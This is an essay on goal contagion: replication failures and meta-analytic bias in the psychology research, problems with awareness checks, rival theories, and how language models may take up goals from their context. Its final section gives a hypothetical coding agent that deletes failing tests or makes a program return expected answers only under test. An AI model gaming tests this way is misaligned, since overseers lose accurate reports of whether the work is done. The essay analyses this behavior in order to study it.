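The intercept in Egger's regression is the predicted effect for an infinitely large study, whose standard error would be zero. With the reported intercept of −0.12 and slope of 2.45, the predicted effect is about 0.65 for a study with 20 people per group (standard error about 0.32), 0.23 for one with 100 per group (about 0.14), and almost zero for one with 1,000 per group (about 0.045).

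PET therefore extrapolates to studies much larger than any that exist, and a few unusual small studies can change the slope of the line. It also treats every difference between small and large studies as bias. Some of the difference could be real, for example if researchers who expected a strong effect chose a strong manipulation and a small sample. Brohmer and colleagues call the method conservative, and an estimate below zero is probably best read as "no detectable effect" rather than as evidence that stories discourage people from pursuing a goal.

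The two methods' estimates, 0.15 and −0.12, are more compatible than they look, because both intervals include every value from −0.02 to 0.11. Trim-and-fill's result is the outlier, and methodologists have criticized the method for years.

Brohmer and colleagues conclude that the true effect is about 0.15. They calculate that between 17 and 22 people would have to observe the behavior for one of them to be influenced by it. The estimate of 0.15 may still be too high. When they applied the selection model to a larger set of 71 effects, chosen by looser criteria, it gave 0.06. The interval for the 13 unpublished and registered effects, which need no correction, has an upper limit of 0.08.

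### How far to trust the meta-analysis

The unpublished studies came from few sources, which weakens the comparison with published ones. Brohmer and colleagues searched two archives and wrote to other laboratories, but received nothing. The 13 effects therefore come from their own laboratory in Graz and from registered reports, and some of the studies dealt with goals, such as physical activity, that no published study had used. Those goals may be less contagious, or the Graz researchers may be bad at producing the effect. Their skill can't be the whole explanation, because Wessler and Hansen, who work in Salzburg, also found no overall effect.

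Results can depend on the laboratory. Five of the papers that Brohmer and colleagues coded come from Gary Latham's research on priming with photographs. According to Replication Index's *Gary Latham* (2026), a critical review of this research, 78% of the priming results from Latham and his collaborators in a meta-analysis of organizational studies were significant, compared with 24% of those from other researchers.

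Replication Index's reviewer thinks selective results are more likely than skill to explain Latham's early success. Three of Latham's early experiments, with 80, 20 and 44 participants, gave t-values of 2.23, 2.23 and 2.04, all just above the threshold for significance. Such values should have a variance of about 1, but these have a variance of 0.01, and one that low would occur by chance about 1% of the time. Latham told the reviewer that there were no unpublished failures and that the studies worked "probably because I do pilot studies". Pilot studies could explain why the effects were real, but not why the t-values were so close together. In four later experiments from the same group, the photographs had an average effect of only 0.13 on people who received no feedback on their performance, with an interval that includes zero.

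A second problem is that the raters often disagreed. Two trained raters decided which effects counted as goal contagion and extracted the numbers, but their agreement was low, with a kappa of .35 (0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect). The average effect hardly changed when the researchers used the second rater's codings instead, which suggests that the disagreements didn't bias it in one direction. But the disagreements also suggest that the theory is too vague for two careful readers to tell which results it predicts. For instance, Brohmer and colleagues found studies of achievement goals that used different stories and measures, with persistence at anagrams in one and the quality of an essay in another. Hardly anyone had closely repeated an earlier experiment.

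The researchers also looked for moderators, variables that make an effect stronger or weaker. They tested whether the effect depended on the medium (text or video), whether the study measured behavior or only the activation of the goal, how many people normally pursue the goal, whether the goal was selfish or helpful, and how strongly the control condition contrasted with the goal. Only the last made a difference, which was tiny and disappeared once the researchers accounted for publication status. Publication status itself made a difference of 0.43 standard deviations, more than any property of the goals or the experiments.

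*On the origin of the reward function*, a review from December 2025, calls the evidence "not yet conclusive" on the basis of the meta-analysis, but adds that various investigations have documented goal contagion. Those investigations are weak evidence, given the signs of publication bias.

### Mental effort

In 2016, Kobe Desender and colleagues reported an effect close to goal contagion, in which people try harder when the person next to them is working on something difficult. Mazza, Voorrips and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment in *Is Mental Effort Exertion Contagious?*, with two of the original researchers on the team.

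Two people sit side by side at one screen, and each responds with one hand to colored squares in their own half. They are faster when a square appears on the same side as the hand they use, and a smaller advantage indicates more mental effort. The advantage shrinks for someone who sees mostly mismatched squares, because they learn to prepare for them. The experimenters gave one person either 90% matching squares (easy) or 10% (hard). The neighbor always had 50%, and a divider kept them from seeing each other's squares. If effort is contagious, the neighbor's advantage should also shrink when the first person has the hard version.

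The original study found this effect with 38 participants, but Mazza and colleagues did not find it with 176 (p = .230). As expected, the first person had a 25-millisecond advantage in the easy version and no significant advantage in the hard one, but the neighbor did not show the same pattern. In a second experiment, 120 people used both hands, which made the task more demanding. The first person adjusted much more strongly, but the neighbor again did not adjust (p = .908). The original effect was also no longer significant when Mazza and colleagues reanalyzed the 2016 data with a statistical model that allows for more differences between participants (p = .450). FORRT's *Is mental effort exertion contagious?*, part of an online atlas of replications, lists this as the only replication so far and records it as failed.

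The team also found a flaw in the original design. Halfway through, the two people swapped roles, and whoever had just finished an easy block always sat next to someone starting an easy block. A habit carried over from a person's own task would therefore look like effort caught from the neighbor. When Mazza and colleagues reversed this pairing for half of the pairs, those neighbors showed the opposite of contagion, but only after the swap, as expected if a habit had carried over. Carryover can't fully explain the 2016 result, because Desender and colleagues also found the effect before the swap, though chance may explain the rest.

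This is only indirect evidence about goal contagion. The neighbors already had the same task and instructions, so they had no new goal to take up. They also had little to infer anything from, so the experiment can't show that people don't take up goals they infer. As Mazza and colleagues point out, people sitting shoulder to shoulder see each other's hands but not their faces or posture, and effort might still spread if they could see those too.

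### How large a test would have to be

If the true effect is about 0.15, the number of people needed in each of two groups follows from a standard formula:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / g²

Here 1.96 corresponds to the usual two-sided 5% significance threshold, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the effect. For g = 0.15, this gives about 700 people per group, or 1,400 in total. Brohmer and colleagues recommend a lower minimum of 1,102 in total because they assume a one-sided test, which looks for an effect only in the predicted direction. The formula squares the effect, so an effect twice as large, 0.30, would require only a quarter as many people, about 175 per group.

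The six studies from 2004 had between 48 and 83 participants each, and 368 altogether. If the true effect is 0.15, the largest study had about a 10% chance of finding a significant difference between the two stories. The comparison of men giving feedback to Ellen, with about 12 men per group, had about a 7% chance. With an effect this weak, the early studies could find a significant difference only by greatly overestimating it. In groups of about 12, the observed difference has to be at least 0.85 to reach significance, more than five times the assumed true effect.

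Later researchers planned their samples around these overestimates. Wessler and Hansen chose about 220 people because the first 2004 study implied an effect of 0.386, although that overall difference had not been significant. If the true effect is 0.15, their first experiment had about a 20% chance of detecting it. Corcoran and colleagues had only about a 31% chance even with 378 students in Graz, so their nonsignificant result is weak evidence against an effect that small. The direction of their results is more informative, since both measures went slightly opposite to the predicted direction.

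Pooling the 13 unpublished and registered effects gives a much more precise estimate and a roughly 90% chance of detecting an effect of 0.15. Their average was −0.01. This is the best evidence against even a small general effect, although most of it comes from one laboratory.

There could still be an effect limited to people who need or value the outcome. Suppose half of people are in this group and show an effect of 0.30, while everyone else shows none, so that the average is 0.15. About 1,400 participants would then also be enough to detect the difference between the two groups. A study of that size could use the original farm story in a place where most readers see that Johan wants money, and recruit equal numbers of students who are and aren't short of money.

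## How to tell automatic from deliberate adoption

Even if a large study found that students who need money hurry after reading the farm story, that wouldn't show that they had caught the goal from Johan. Some of them might have thought that earning a little extra was a good idea and decided to do the same. Such people could account for all of an average effect of 0.15 standard deviations, if one reader in five made this decision and worked 0.75 standard deviations harder, and nobody else reacted to the story.

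Researchers have mostly tried to rule this out by asking participants about it afterward.

### Asking people what they intended

Aarts and colleagues relied on ratings of intention and on a debriefing. One problem is that the ratings did not directly measure the goals in question. In the money study, students rated how much they had intended to work quickly, and the researchers treated the answers as a measure of consciously striving for money. But a student could know that they wanted the money and still feel that they had clicked at an ordinary pace. In the study with the five-minute delay, the goal the men had supposedly caught was casual sex, but they rated how much they had aimed to help the female student and how important this was to them. A man who knew he hoped to impress her might have given a middling answer to both questions.

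The men's ratings of intention and importance were also only weakly correlated with how much they helped (r = .17 and .12, neither significant). With 65 men, though, the 95% confidence interval around .17 runs from about −.08 to .40, so the data are compatible with either no relationship or a fairly strong one.

Measurement error makes this worse, because it pulls correlations toward zero:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the rating × reliability of the behavior)

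Reliability is the share of the variation in a measure that isn't noise. Nobody knows what it was here, but if it was 0.5 for the single rating and 0.6 for the helping score, a true correlation of .40 would shrink to about .22, and a study with 65 people would have only about a 42% chance of detecting it. In *Correlation analysis to investigate unconscious mental processes*, Malejka, Vadillo and colleagues (2021) warn against treating a nonsignificant correlation as evidence that awareness and behavior are unrelated. They reanalyzed one published claim that people suppress memories unconsciously, allowing for unreliable measures. They found no support to moderate support for it, depending on the correlation they assumed conscious processing would produce.

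Aarts and colleagues also adjusted their results for the ratings and found that the story's effect remained. This adjustment has the same weakness, because adjusting for a noisy rating removes only part of the influence of what the rating measures.

It would be better to compare the story's effect on behavior with its effect on the ratings. According to *Neural correlates of unconscious processing in functional magnetic resonance imaging*, researchers who study unconscious perception usually don't make this comparison. They find a significant effect on one measure and no significant effect on a measure of awareness, and infer a difference that they haven't tested. In the money study, among students short of money, the farm story changed the time spent on the message by about one standard deviation, but it raised the average intention rating only from 4.64 to 4.96 out of 10, or about 0.1 standard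 deviations. If the groups were of equal size, the gap between these two effects is a little over two standard errors. So the story probably did affect the ratings less than the behavior, but this might happen even if the students knew exactly what they wanted, because the rating came from a single noisy question about working quickly.

### The case against the awareness checks

Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, argue that such problems are typical. They reviewed several areas of research and found little convincing evidence that unconscious influences affect decisions at all. They set four requirements for a check on awareness:

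- Reliability. Things that don't affect the behavior, such as wanting to please the experimenter, shouldn't affect the answers.
- Relevance. The questions should cover only information that bears on the behavior.
- Immediacy. The check should come during the behavior or as soon as possible afterward, before people forget.
- Sensitivity. People should get the best possible conditions for remembering, such as the same cues they had when they acted.

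The debriefing in the money study does badly on immediacy, because it came after a lottery and a filler study that took about 20 minutes. It also does badly on relevance. Aarts and colleagues report that no student realized the true nature of the study or saw how its parts were connected, but a student could have decided to follow Johan's example without knowing that the experimenters had planned it.

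The sensitivity of an awareness test can change its result. Bargh and colleagues checked awareness in the walking study by running a separate experiment, in which 19 participants did the word task and answered questions immediately afterward. Only one showed any awareness of a connection between the words and old age. Newell and Shanks object that most of the questions were irrelevant and that the researchers didn't report the answers by group. When Doyen and colleagues repeated the study, they instead asked participants to pick the theme from four pictures, one of which showed an elderly person. On this test, participants who had seen the words about old age were significantly more aware of the theme than those who hadn't.

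Pooling many weak awareness checks can also reveal awareness that no single study detects. *Regressive research* describes a meta-analysis of 67 experiments on learning where to look in a visual display. None of the experiments found significant awareness of the patterns participants were learning, but together they showed a small but clear effect (d = 0.16, interval 0.10 to 0.22). The average check had only about a 20% chance of detecting awareness. The checks are also often unreliable. *Progressing, not regressing* examined 18 experiments on unconscious processing and found acceptable reliability in four. Reliability was near zero or negative in half of the 18, according to *Kelley’s Paradox and strength skewness in research on unconscious mental processes*.

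Studies often exclude participants who guess that the story was meant to influence them. If the check for awareness is noisy, some people who knew will pass as unaware, and their behavior can produce an effect that looks unconscious. In Wessler and Hansen's research, both the small effect in the second pilot study and the interaction with Anita's university lost significance after such exclusions. Aware participants may have contributed to these results, but the smaller samples could also explain the loss of significance.

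### The replies

Several psychologists replied in commentaries published with the review. Jonathan Evans objected that Newell and Shanks presume a decision is conscious until someone proves otherwise. He argued that if researchers started from the opposite presumption, it would be even harder to prove from the same evidence that decisions are conscious. Ap Dijksterhuis and colleagues pointed out that conscious thoughts must come from somewhere, and that well over 100 papers report effects of priming on behavior.

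The number of papers proves little if journals prefer positive results, but the point about the burden of proof is good, because a failed awareness check doesn't show that people were aware. Newell and Shanks answer that conscious states pass a causal test, since changing a belief changes behavior. For example, someone who believes that a switch works the light will press it, but will stop after learning that it is disconnected. Newell and Shanks know of no undisputed case in which a state that people can't report has the same kind of influence.

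Sher and Winkielman (2014) accept that evidence for unconscious influence is only as good as the measure of awareness, but they think Newell and Shanks understate that evidence. In their view, knowing something and being able to report it are separate abilities, and the way the mind is organized makes it likely that people sometimes have one without the other.

Stricter checks also have a drawback, because early questions can disturb an automatic process, as Corcoran and colleagues point out. A check that comes soon enough to detect a fleeting intention may therefore create that intention. One solution is to randomly assign some participants to be interrupted with questions right after the message on the screen and others to finish the task undisturbed.

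Better measures may not be enough. *The Challenge of Inferring Unconscious Mental Processes* shows that the usual data, a performance score and an awareness score for each person, generally can't show whether one process or two separate ones produced the scores. In 2025, Stockart, Schreiber and colleagues, in *Studying unconscious processing*, listed ten recommendations that researchers with different theories agreed on and nine issues they couldn't settle. Phillips, in *Better methods won’t achieve consensus in consciousness science*, welcomes most of the recommendations but expects the disagreement to continue even if everyone follows them, because it is partly about what consciousness is.

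### Unaware of what?

Part of the dispute about goal contagion comes from confusing two kinds of cause that a person might not know about. Newell and Shanks distinguish the proximal cause of a decision, which operates when the person decides, from distal causes, which came earlier. In their example, your mother once told you that spinach is a good source of iron, so you now believe it is healthy and order it. You may have forgotten what she said, but you know why you are ordering spinach, and it would be odd to call the choice unconscious.

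They use the distinction to challenge the conclusion of an experiment by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. People chose among four identical pairs of stockings and tended to pick the one farthest to the right. They said they had chosen it for its quality and denied that its position had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often don't know why they do things. But people usually look at such a row from left to right. If they prefer each new pair as long as it seems no worse than the one before, they will choose the final pair. Position then affects only the order of the comparisons, and "quality" is a fair description of what the person was judging.

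Johan's story could be a distal cause in the same way. A student reads it, wants some money, and hurries. If the student says "I hurried because I could use the money", they correctly report the proximal cause, even if they have forgotten the story. Goal contagion could then be real without any unconscious goal, because the student is unaware only of where the goal came from.

Following a role model is different because the example is part of the reason for the decision. A student who thinks "Johan is right, I should earn something before the summer" would probably mention Johan if asked soon enough. A useful test therefore has to show whether the student knows that another person's behavior gave them the goal, and asking about working fast doesn't show this.

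### Thoughts mistaken for one's own reaction

Other explanations don't require anyone to take up another person's goal. Chris Loersch and Keith Payne, who had both worked on the racquetball experiments, proposed the situated inference model of priming in 2011. In this model, a prime makes some content come to mind easily. People mistake that content for their own reaction to whatever they are attending to, and use it to answer whatever question the situation raises, such as what a stranger is like or, when they are choosing what to do, what they themselves want.

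In the money study, the story brings money to mind, and the message on the screen then mentions a paid task. The reader notices that they are thinking of money, takes the thought for a reaction to the offer, and concludes that the offer is attractive.

The model can also explain the results for Ellen and Edwin. A story about seeing a woman home brings romance to mind, and a romantic thought could plausibly be a reaction to a request from a woman but not, at least for these participants, to a request from a man. The effect remained after five minutes of drawing, which is harder to explain because thoughts usually fade faster than that. But a man might have concluded while reading that he was in the mood for romance, and that conclusion could have lasted.

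Laurin's explanation of goal contagion is similar to situated inference. Both involve a mistake about where a thought came from, and both can explain why only students short of money hurried. But Laurin's explanation requires readers to infer Johan's goal first, while under situated inference any story that brings money to mind should have this effect, even if nobody in it wants money. An experiment could add a third story in which Johan spends the month cataloging old coins as a volunteer. If its readers hurry as much as readers of the farm story, they don't need to infer a goal.

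Newell and Shanks mention the model briefly because it counts against the idea that primes trigger behavior directly. They note that the same prime sometimes makes people act in line with it and sometimes against it. A direct link from a word to an action would not easily produce both effects, but an inference can lead to either, depending on what the person is judging.

### Learning what is worth wanting

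Other people's choices are also evidence of how valuable a goal is. If a student gives up a month of vacation for farm work, that student presumably thinks the money is worth it, and someone in a similar position can learn from this. The observer reasons much as they would when inferring the goal, but draws a conclusion about its value.

Suppose, with invented numbers again, that a reader gives a 0.5 chance that working before a vacation is worth the trouble. An informed student would choose to work with probability 0.6 if it is worth it and 0.3 if it isn't. Reading about Johan's choice raises the reader's estimate to 0.67, and a second student who independently makes the same choice raises it to 0.80. But if Johan chose without knowing what the work involves, his choice is equally likely whether or not the work is worth it, and the estimate stays at 0.5. A reader who has done farm work every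 summer and starts at 0.95 moves only to about 0.97 after reading about an informed Johan.

Experiments show that people's choices respond to what others choose. In a 2006 study, Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts had 14,341 people listen to songs on a website and download the ones they liked. All 48 songs were by unknown bands. Some visitors could see how often others had downloaded each song, which made popular songs more popular, unpopular songs less popular, and success harder to predict. These visitors had a sensible reason to pay attention to the download counts, which could help them find a good song without listening to all 48.

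Watching someone else's choices can shift people's preferences even when that person has no extra information. In a 2016 brain-imaging study by Shinsuke Suzuki and colleagues, people repeatedly chose between a sure $10 and a gamble for a larger prize. In other rounds, they watched someone else make such choices and tried to predict them. They accepted more gambles themselves after watching a person who liked risk, and fewer after watching a cautious person. They could already see the odds and prizes, so the other person's choices gave them no new information about the gambles. At most, those choices suggested how much risk is reasonable. As people's preferences shifted, one brain region, the caudate nucleus, also changed how it responded to risk, but the brain's representation of the gambles' average payoffs did not change.

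This looks like contagion, as Suzuki and colleagues call it, but someone unsure how cautious to be might reasonably take another person's caution into account. Loersch and colleagues cite work by Noah Goldstein and Robert Cialdini in which people inferred their own preferences from the behavior of members of their group, as they might from their own behavior. On this view, students responded only to players from Ohio State because a fellow student's behavior is better evidence of what they would enjoy.

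Social learning doesn't explain the money study very well. The students who hurried were the ones short of money. They already knew they wanted some, so one fictional character couldn't teach them much. Learning should matter most to people who are undecided. It is a better explanation for goals that are new to the observer, such as trying an unfamiliar hobby.

### Adopting a goal for a reason

In *Cognitive and Social Action* (1995), the Italian cognitive scientists Rosaria Conte and Cristiano Castelfranchi developed a theory of how one agent comes to adopt another's goals. An autonomous agent, in their theory, doesn't take up a new goal just because someone else has it. It must see the new goal as serving a goal that it already has. The structure is:

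1. The agent already has some goal, P.
2. It believes that another agent's achieving Q would help bring about P.
3. It therefore adopts the goal that the other agent achieve Q.

A baker wants customers to get their bread because they pay for it. Two people carrying a sofa adopt each other's goals because they both want it upstairs. Conte and Castelfranchi also allow for benevolence, where the agent wants the other person's good for its own sake, as most parents do.

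In all these cases, the agent wants *the other* to succeed, like the toddler who hands over the pencil. The readers of the farm story wanted money for themselves, but the same principle applies to them with a small change. A reader who wants a vacation and learns from Johan's plan that a month's work can pay for one has a reason to earn money too.

Deliberate adoption depends on the belief in the second step, which goal contagion lacks. If that belief changes, the agent should drop the new goal, as with the reader whose trip turns out to be free. The agent need not be conscious of the belief, so someone can adopt a goal for a reason without being able to report that reason.

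### Three tests

The automatic and deliberate accounts predict different results when an experimenter changes the reasons for adopting a goal, gives the observer a conflicting commitment, or asks the observer where the goal came from.

| Test | Goal contagion | Situated inference | Social learning | Deliberate adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The observed person knows what the goal is worth | No difference | No difference | More uptake | More uptake |
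| The observer has a conflicting commitment | Less uptake only if the commitment is active in mind | Less uptake if it makes the thought seem less like the observer's own | Observer may value the goal but not pursue it | Little or no uptake |
| The observer can report the real cause | No | No, and uptake should stop once they see it | Sometimes | Yes |

To test whether people adopt a goal for a reason, the experimenter has to change the evidence that the goal is worth pursuing and leave everything else alone. Making the person in the story successful or admirable isn't enough, because this could also make the goal more appealing, which matters in goal contagion too. For example, students could watch another participant give up a coffee break to get to a paid task sooner. Half of them learn that the participant knows how much the task pays, and half learn that the participant doesn't. The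 behavior and the goal are the same in both cases. If students hurry more in the first case, they are following a reason, but if they hurry equally in both, they are not treating the participant's choice as evidence.

Someone deciding deliberately should also give more weight to a person who knows the subject than to a friend who doesn't, while goal contagion seems to depend more on closeness. The racquetball study varied only closeness, since a university label doesn't indicate who understands football tactics. A study that varied both could compare a stranger who is an expert with a friend who isn't.

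Success may have opposite effects on automatic and deliberate adoption. Reading that Johan came home with his wages should satisfy a goal the reader caught automatically, if McCulloch and colleagues are right, and so reduce the reader's pursuit of it, but it should encourage a reader who treats his plan as an example to follow.

In Conte and Castelfranchi's theory, an agent checks a new goal against its existing ones, so a conflicting promise should normally stop it from adopting the goal. For example, students might promise at the start of a session to click slowly and carefully because the research depends on it. Those who decide whether to pursue the money should take this promise into account. In goal contagion, the promise should keep students clicking slowly only if it is active enough to compete with the goal, because according to Corcoran and colleagues, an active goal directs behavior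 until the person fulfills it or other goals suppress it. In Huang and Bargh's stronger version, the goal might direct behavior even against the person's other interests.

If students hurried even though they could repeat the promise when asked, that would suggest they adopted the goal automatically. But people also break promises on purpose, so this test works best together with the question about causes. The story about the expectant father doesn't settle this, because the commitment in it was Bas's, not the reader's.

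Researchers should ask participants in both the experimental and control groups, soon after they act, how much the other person's behavior affected what they did. If readers adopted Johan's goal deliberately, the farm story should raise these ratings as well as their speed. If they adopted it automatically, the story should raise their speed much more than their ratings. The study must be large enough to detect that difference.

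Uhlmann's *The Problem of the Null in the Verification of Unconscious Cognition* addresses the difficulty of proving unawareness from a null result. Newell and Shanks credit earlier work by Uhlmann and colleagues with one solution, which is to have outsiders read about the experiment and guess why the participants hurried. If their guesses are as accurate as the participants' own explanations, the participants probably have no special knowledge of the cause. A more direct method is to warn readers, just before the clicking task, that the story may have made them think about money. Situated inference and Laurin's account both predict that this would remove the effect. The warning should make little difference to people who decided to hurry for a reason, because they still have that reason.

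All three tests can be used with language models as well as people, although a report of a cause needs more care when it comes from a model. No published study of goal contagion has combined the tests, and most existing experiments were designed to find out whether participants had a goal at all. Hurrying at a different task rules out mimicry, and helping after a delay rules out an idea that was only briefly active. But neither result distinguishes automatic from deliberate adoption, because people who decide to pursue a goal also find new ways to reach it and remember it five minutes later.

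### Why value doesn't settle it

Aarts and colleagues predicted the difference between richer and poorer students from goal contagion, since people pursue an active goal harder the more they value it. Situated inference also predicts it, since people who need money more easily accept a thought of money as their own. The difference is therefore not a clear sign of deliberate choice, even though the students who hurried were the ones with a good reason to.

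Testing whether behavior depends on the value of its outcome can rule out habit. Newell and Shanks describe work by the psychologist Anthony Dickinson on rats that press a lever for food. Once the pressing is habitual, the rats continue even after the experimenter has made the food unattractive, for instance by pairing it with poison. A rat pursuing the food as a goal should stop. So if students keep going only when they want the money, they probably have a goal, but this doesn't show whether they adopted it automatically or deliberately.

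A better clue is whether the story changes how much people value the goal. Social learning makes the goal seem more worthwhile, whereas goal contagion can merely make it active. The 2004 study of men's desire for casual sex had little room to show an increase, so using the same measure with a goal that about half of people want would be much more informative.

Some readers may adopt the goal deliberately and others automatically, and a researcher can't tell from an average whether a sample is split this way or everyone does a little of both. One person can also do both in sequence. A reader might start hurrying without knowing why, notice it, and then decide that the money is worth having. If the researcher asks only at the end, the adoption will seem to have been deliberate from the start.

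Deliberate adoption can also become automatic. A new employee decides to follow the example of the most experienced person in the office, and after a few months does so without thinking about it. Javier Bernacer and colleagues, in another commentary on Newell and Shanks, argue that such habits belong in a separate category, because people begin them consciously and can take back control whenever something goes wrong. Newell and Shanks doubt that habits involve decisions at all. The tests could well give a mixed result for this employee. If the experienced colleague turned out to be incompetent, the employee would stop following the example, which suggests they had a reason for following it. But on any given morning, the employee might not be able to say where the day's priorities came from.

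## How a language model takes up a goal from its context

A language model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed while people use it. If an agent starts out repairing a program and ends up trying only to pass the automated tests, the change must have come through its context.

In the example of the repairing agent and another agent's log, this could happen by three routes:

- A stated instruction. The log contains the sentence "get the tests to pass by any means", and the model obeys it.
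- A continued pattern. The log contains twenty edits that each delete a failing test, and the model produces a twenty-first. It needn't represent what the edits were for.
- An inferred goal. The model works out that the other agent wanted the tests to pass at any cost, then pursues this by means that aren't in the log, such as making the program return the expected answers only when a test runs.

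Following an instruction, continuing a pattern and taking up a goal correspond, in people, to obeying a request, mimicry and goal uptake. An experimenter can separate them by removing every instruction from the log and taking away the agent's permission to edit tests. A model that only continues a pattern then has nothing to copy, whereas one that has taken up the goal should look for another way to reach it.

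The third route requires a model to infer goals from behavior, and some models do this well. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (Gusmão, Oren and colleagues, 2026) tested models on planning problems about stacking blocks, delivering packages and similar tasks. Each problem listed the possible goals, about 14 on average, and some of the actions an agent had taken. When GPT-OSS-20B, a small OpenAI model, saw 10% of the actions, its top choices included the true goal in 67% of problems, though this figure is inflated because the model tied nearly five goals for first place on average. When it saw all the actions, the figure rose to 97%. GPT-5.4 went from 47% to 79%. GPT-4o scored about 44% in both cases, so it seems to have relied on its prior expectations about the goals and made little use of the actions. The prompt asked for the goal, so these results can't show that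 models infer goals unprompted.

Models also represent goals internally to some extent. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had GPT-OSS-20B move through a grid toward a goal square. They could decode the goal's approximate location and the model's next moves from its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. They also put a key in a grid with no door. The agent picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves went toward it. This is more like goal priming than goal contagion, since no other agent's behavior made the key look worth having.

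### Context as evidence about the task

In-context learning is researchers' term for a model picking up a task from examples in its context. If GPT-3 is given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", its most probable next word is "Polish". The prompt doesn't say that the task is to give nationalities, and "a physicist" would be just as true.

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, trace this ability to the structure of ordinary documents. A biography tends to move from name to nationality to occupation, so a model that has worked out that it is reading a biography can predict the next words better. Xie and colleagues call whatever the parts of a document have in common a concept. The model never sees the concept and has to infer it:

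p(output | prompt) = sum over concepts of p(output | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt)

As examples accumulate, the model assigns nearly all the probability to one concept and answers accordingly. Xie and colleagues proved that this works for an idealized model that has perfectly learned the distribution of its training text, provided that a simple random process generates that text. The right concept must occur in the training text, and the examples must carry enough information about it to outweigh their odd format. Real biographies, for instance, don't jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". On this view, a context selects among tasks the model already knows, much as the farm story seems to have activated a goal that some students already had.

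The same reasoning can apply to goals. As an invented example, suppose an agent's instructions make goal A 99 times as probable as goal B, but each step in the log that follows is 1.5 times as likely if the goal is B. By Bayes' rule, the odds of B over A after n steps are 1.5ⁿ / 99.

| Steps seen | Odds of B to A | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 8 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
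| 12 | 1.31 | 0.57 |
| 16 | 6.63 | 0.87 |

Each step is equally strong evidence, but the first eight raise the probability of task B by 0.20 and the next eight raise it by 0.66. An agent could therefore seem unaffected by the log for some time and then change quickly. Even if stronger instructions set the starting odds of B at 1 to 9,999, B still becomes the more probable task at step 23, instead of step 12.

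This calculation treats the steps as independent, although twenty edits that follow from one plan may provide little more evidence than the first few. It also allows for only two goals. More seriously, it doesn't distinguish the other agent's task from the model's own. The two are the same for a model that simply continues a document, because continuing the log means writing what its author would do next. But an assistant with its own instructions could be certain that the other agent was pursuing B and still pursue A. So the calculation describes goal inference, and describes uptake only if the model also treats the inferred task as its own.

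### A formula and a test

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, developed this idea into a formula that can be fitted to a model's behavior:

log odds of the concept = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

Here b is the log of the prior odds, N is the number of examples providing evidence, γ is the weight of the first example, and α controls how quickly later examples lose weight. The term a·m is the shift in the prior from activation steering, in which an experimenter adds a vector with strength m to the model's activations to push the model toward a concept.

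The example with goals A and B is the case with no steering and α = 0, where b = −4.60 (the natural log of 1/99) and γ = 0.41 (the natural log of 1.5). If α is 0.3, B becomes more probable than A at step 33, or at step 87 if the starting odds are 1 to 9,999. Strong instructions therefore protect an agent for much longer if later steps count for less.

To test the formula, Bigelow and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B up to 128 example questions about whether it would say various statements, each answered as a particular persona would, such as a psychopath or someone who believes life has no meaning. They then asked the model questions of the same kind. The probability that it answered like the persona followed an S-shaped curve. The formula predicted the results at steering strengths left out of the fitting, with an average correlation of 0.98. It also predicted how many examples it would take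 before the model was more likely than not to answer like the persona (r = 0.97). Two other small models gave similar results, and the larger Llama-3.1-70B started to match the personas after only a few examples.

The formula fits impressively well, but it has four adjustable parameters and fits averages better than individual responses. Other learning processes could also produce S-shaped curves. *AutoElicit* (2024), which uses language models to suggest priors for statistical models, describes evidence that in-context learning isn't truly Bayesian because it violates the martingale property. Roughly, this property requires that a model's predictions stay the same on average as examples it generated are added to its context.

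For goal uptake, a bigger limitation is that the examples and the test questions have the same form, so a model could match the persona by continuing a pattern of answers without representing any of the persona's goals.

### How many peers it takes

An agent that works in a group may also read how many other agents have accepted something. Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026) measured the effect of that number in *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*. They told a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, how many of its ten peers had accepted a claim such as "Tomorrow it will be 22°C in Boston", then compared the model's probabilities for answering "ADOPT" and "DECLINE".

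The probability of adopting the claim again rose along an S-shaped curve. Banerjee and Moghaddas define the threshold as the number of peers at which it reaches 50%, and found that three things moved it:

- Plausibility. When they repeated the experiment with Mistral-7B, the threshold was 2.1 peers for 22°C, 5.2 for 35°C and 9.9 for 45°C.
- Source reliability. For a plausible claim, Qwen needed 3 peers if they were professional meteorologists and 9.4 if they were people known for spreading rumors.
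- Disposition. An agent with a credulous persona accepted even implausible claims from a single peer, while skeptical ones never accepted any.

Prior information also mattered, as telling the model about a heat wave raised the threshold for 22°C. The sum of the effects of plausibility, source and disposition explained 92% of the variation in Qwen's thresholds and 80% in Mistral's. Banerjee and Moghaddas conclude that all three work through how well a claim fits the model's prior beliefs.

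The curves had much the same shape wherever the threshold was. This doesn't quite fit Bayesian inference, in which each unreliable peer should count for less, which would flatten the curve as well as shift it to the right.

The study is about beliefs, and its results may not carry over to goals. If ten forecasters accept a claim, that is evidence that it is true. A goal can't be true or false, although other agents' choices can be evidence that it is worth pursuing. The prompt also states what the peers accept, so the model doesn't have to infer it from their behavior. The standard persona in the system prompt was someone who tends to accept what enough trusted peers accept, unless it is clearly false, so some of the threshold effect may come from the model following this instruction.

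Banerjee and Moghaddas also connected 30 such agents in a network and gradually added agents that never gave up the claim. Once the whole network accepted it, the others kept accepting it even after the experimenters removed all the agents that never gave it up. This happened even with the implausible claim. If goals spread in the same way, keeping a goal out of a group of agents would be much easier than removing it later.

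### Behavior to continue or information to consult

A model can continue a pattern that has no goal behind it. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had models keep a running total over many turns by looking up a number and adding it each time. They replaced some of the model's earlier answers with wrong ones. The more errors they inserted, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Very large models were almost perfect at that turn without these errors, but were still less accurate with them. Nobody was trying to get the sums wrong, so the models had no goal to infer.

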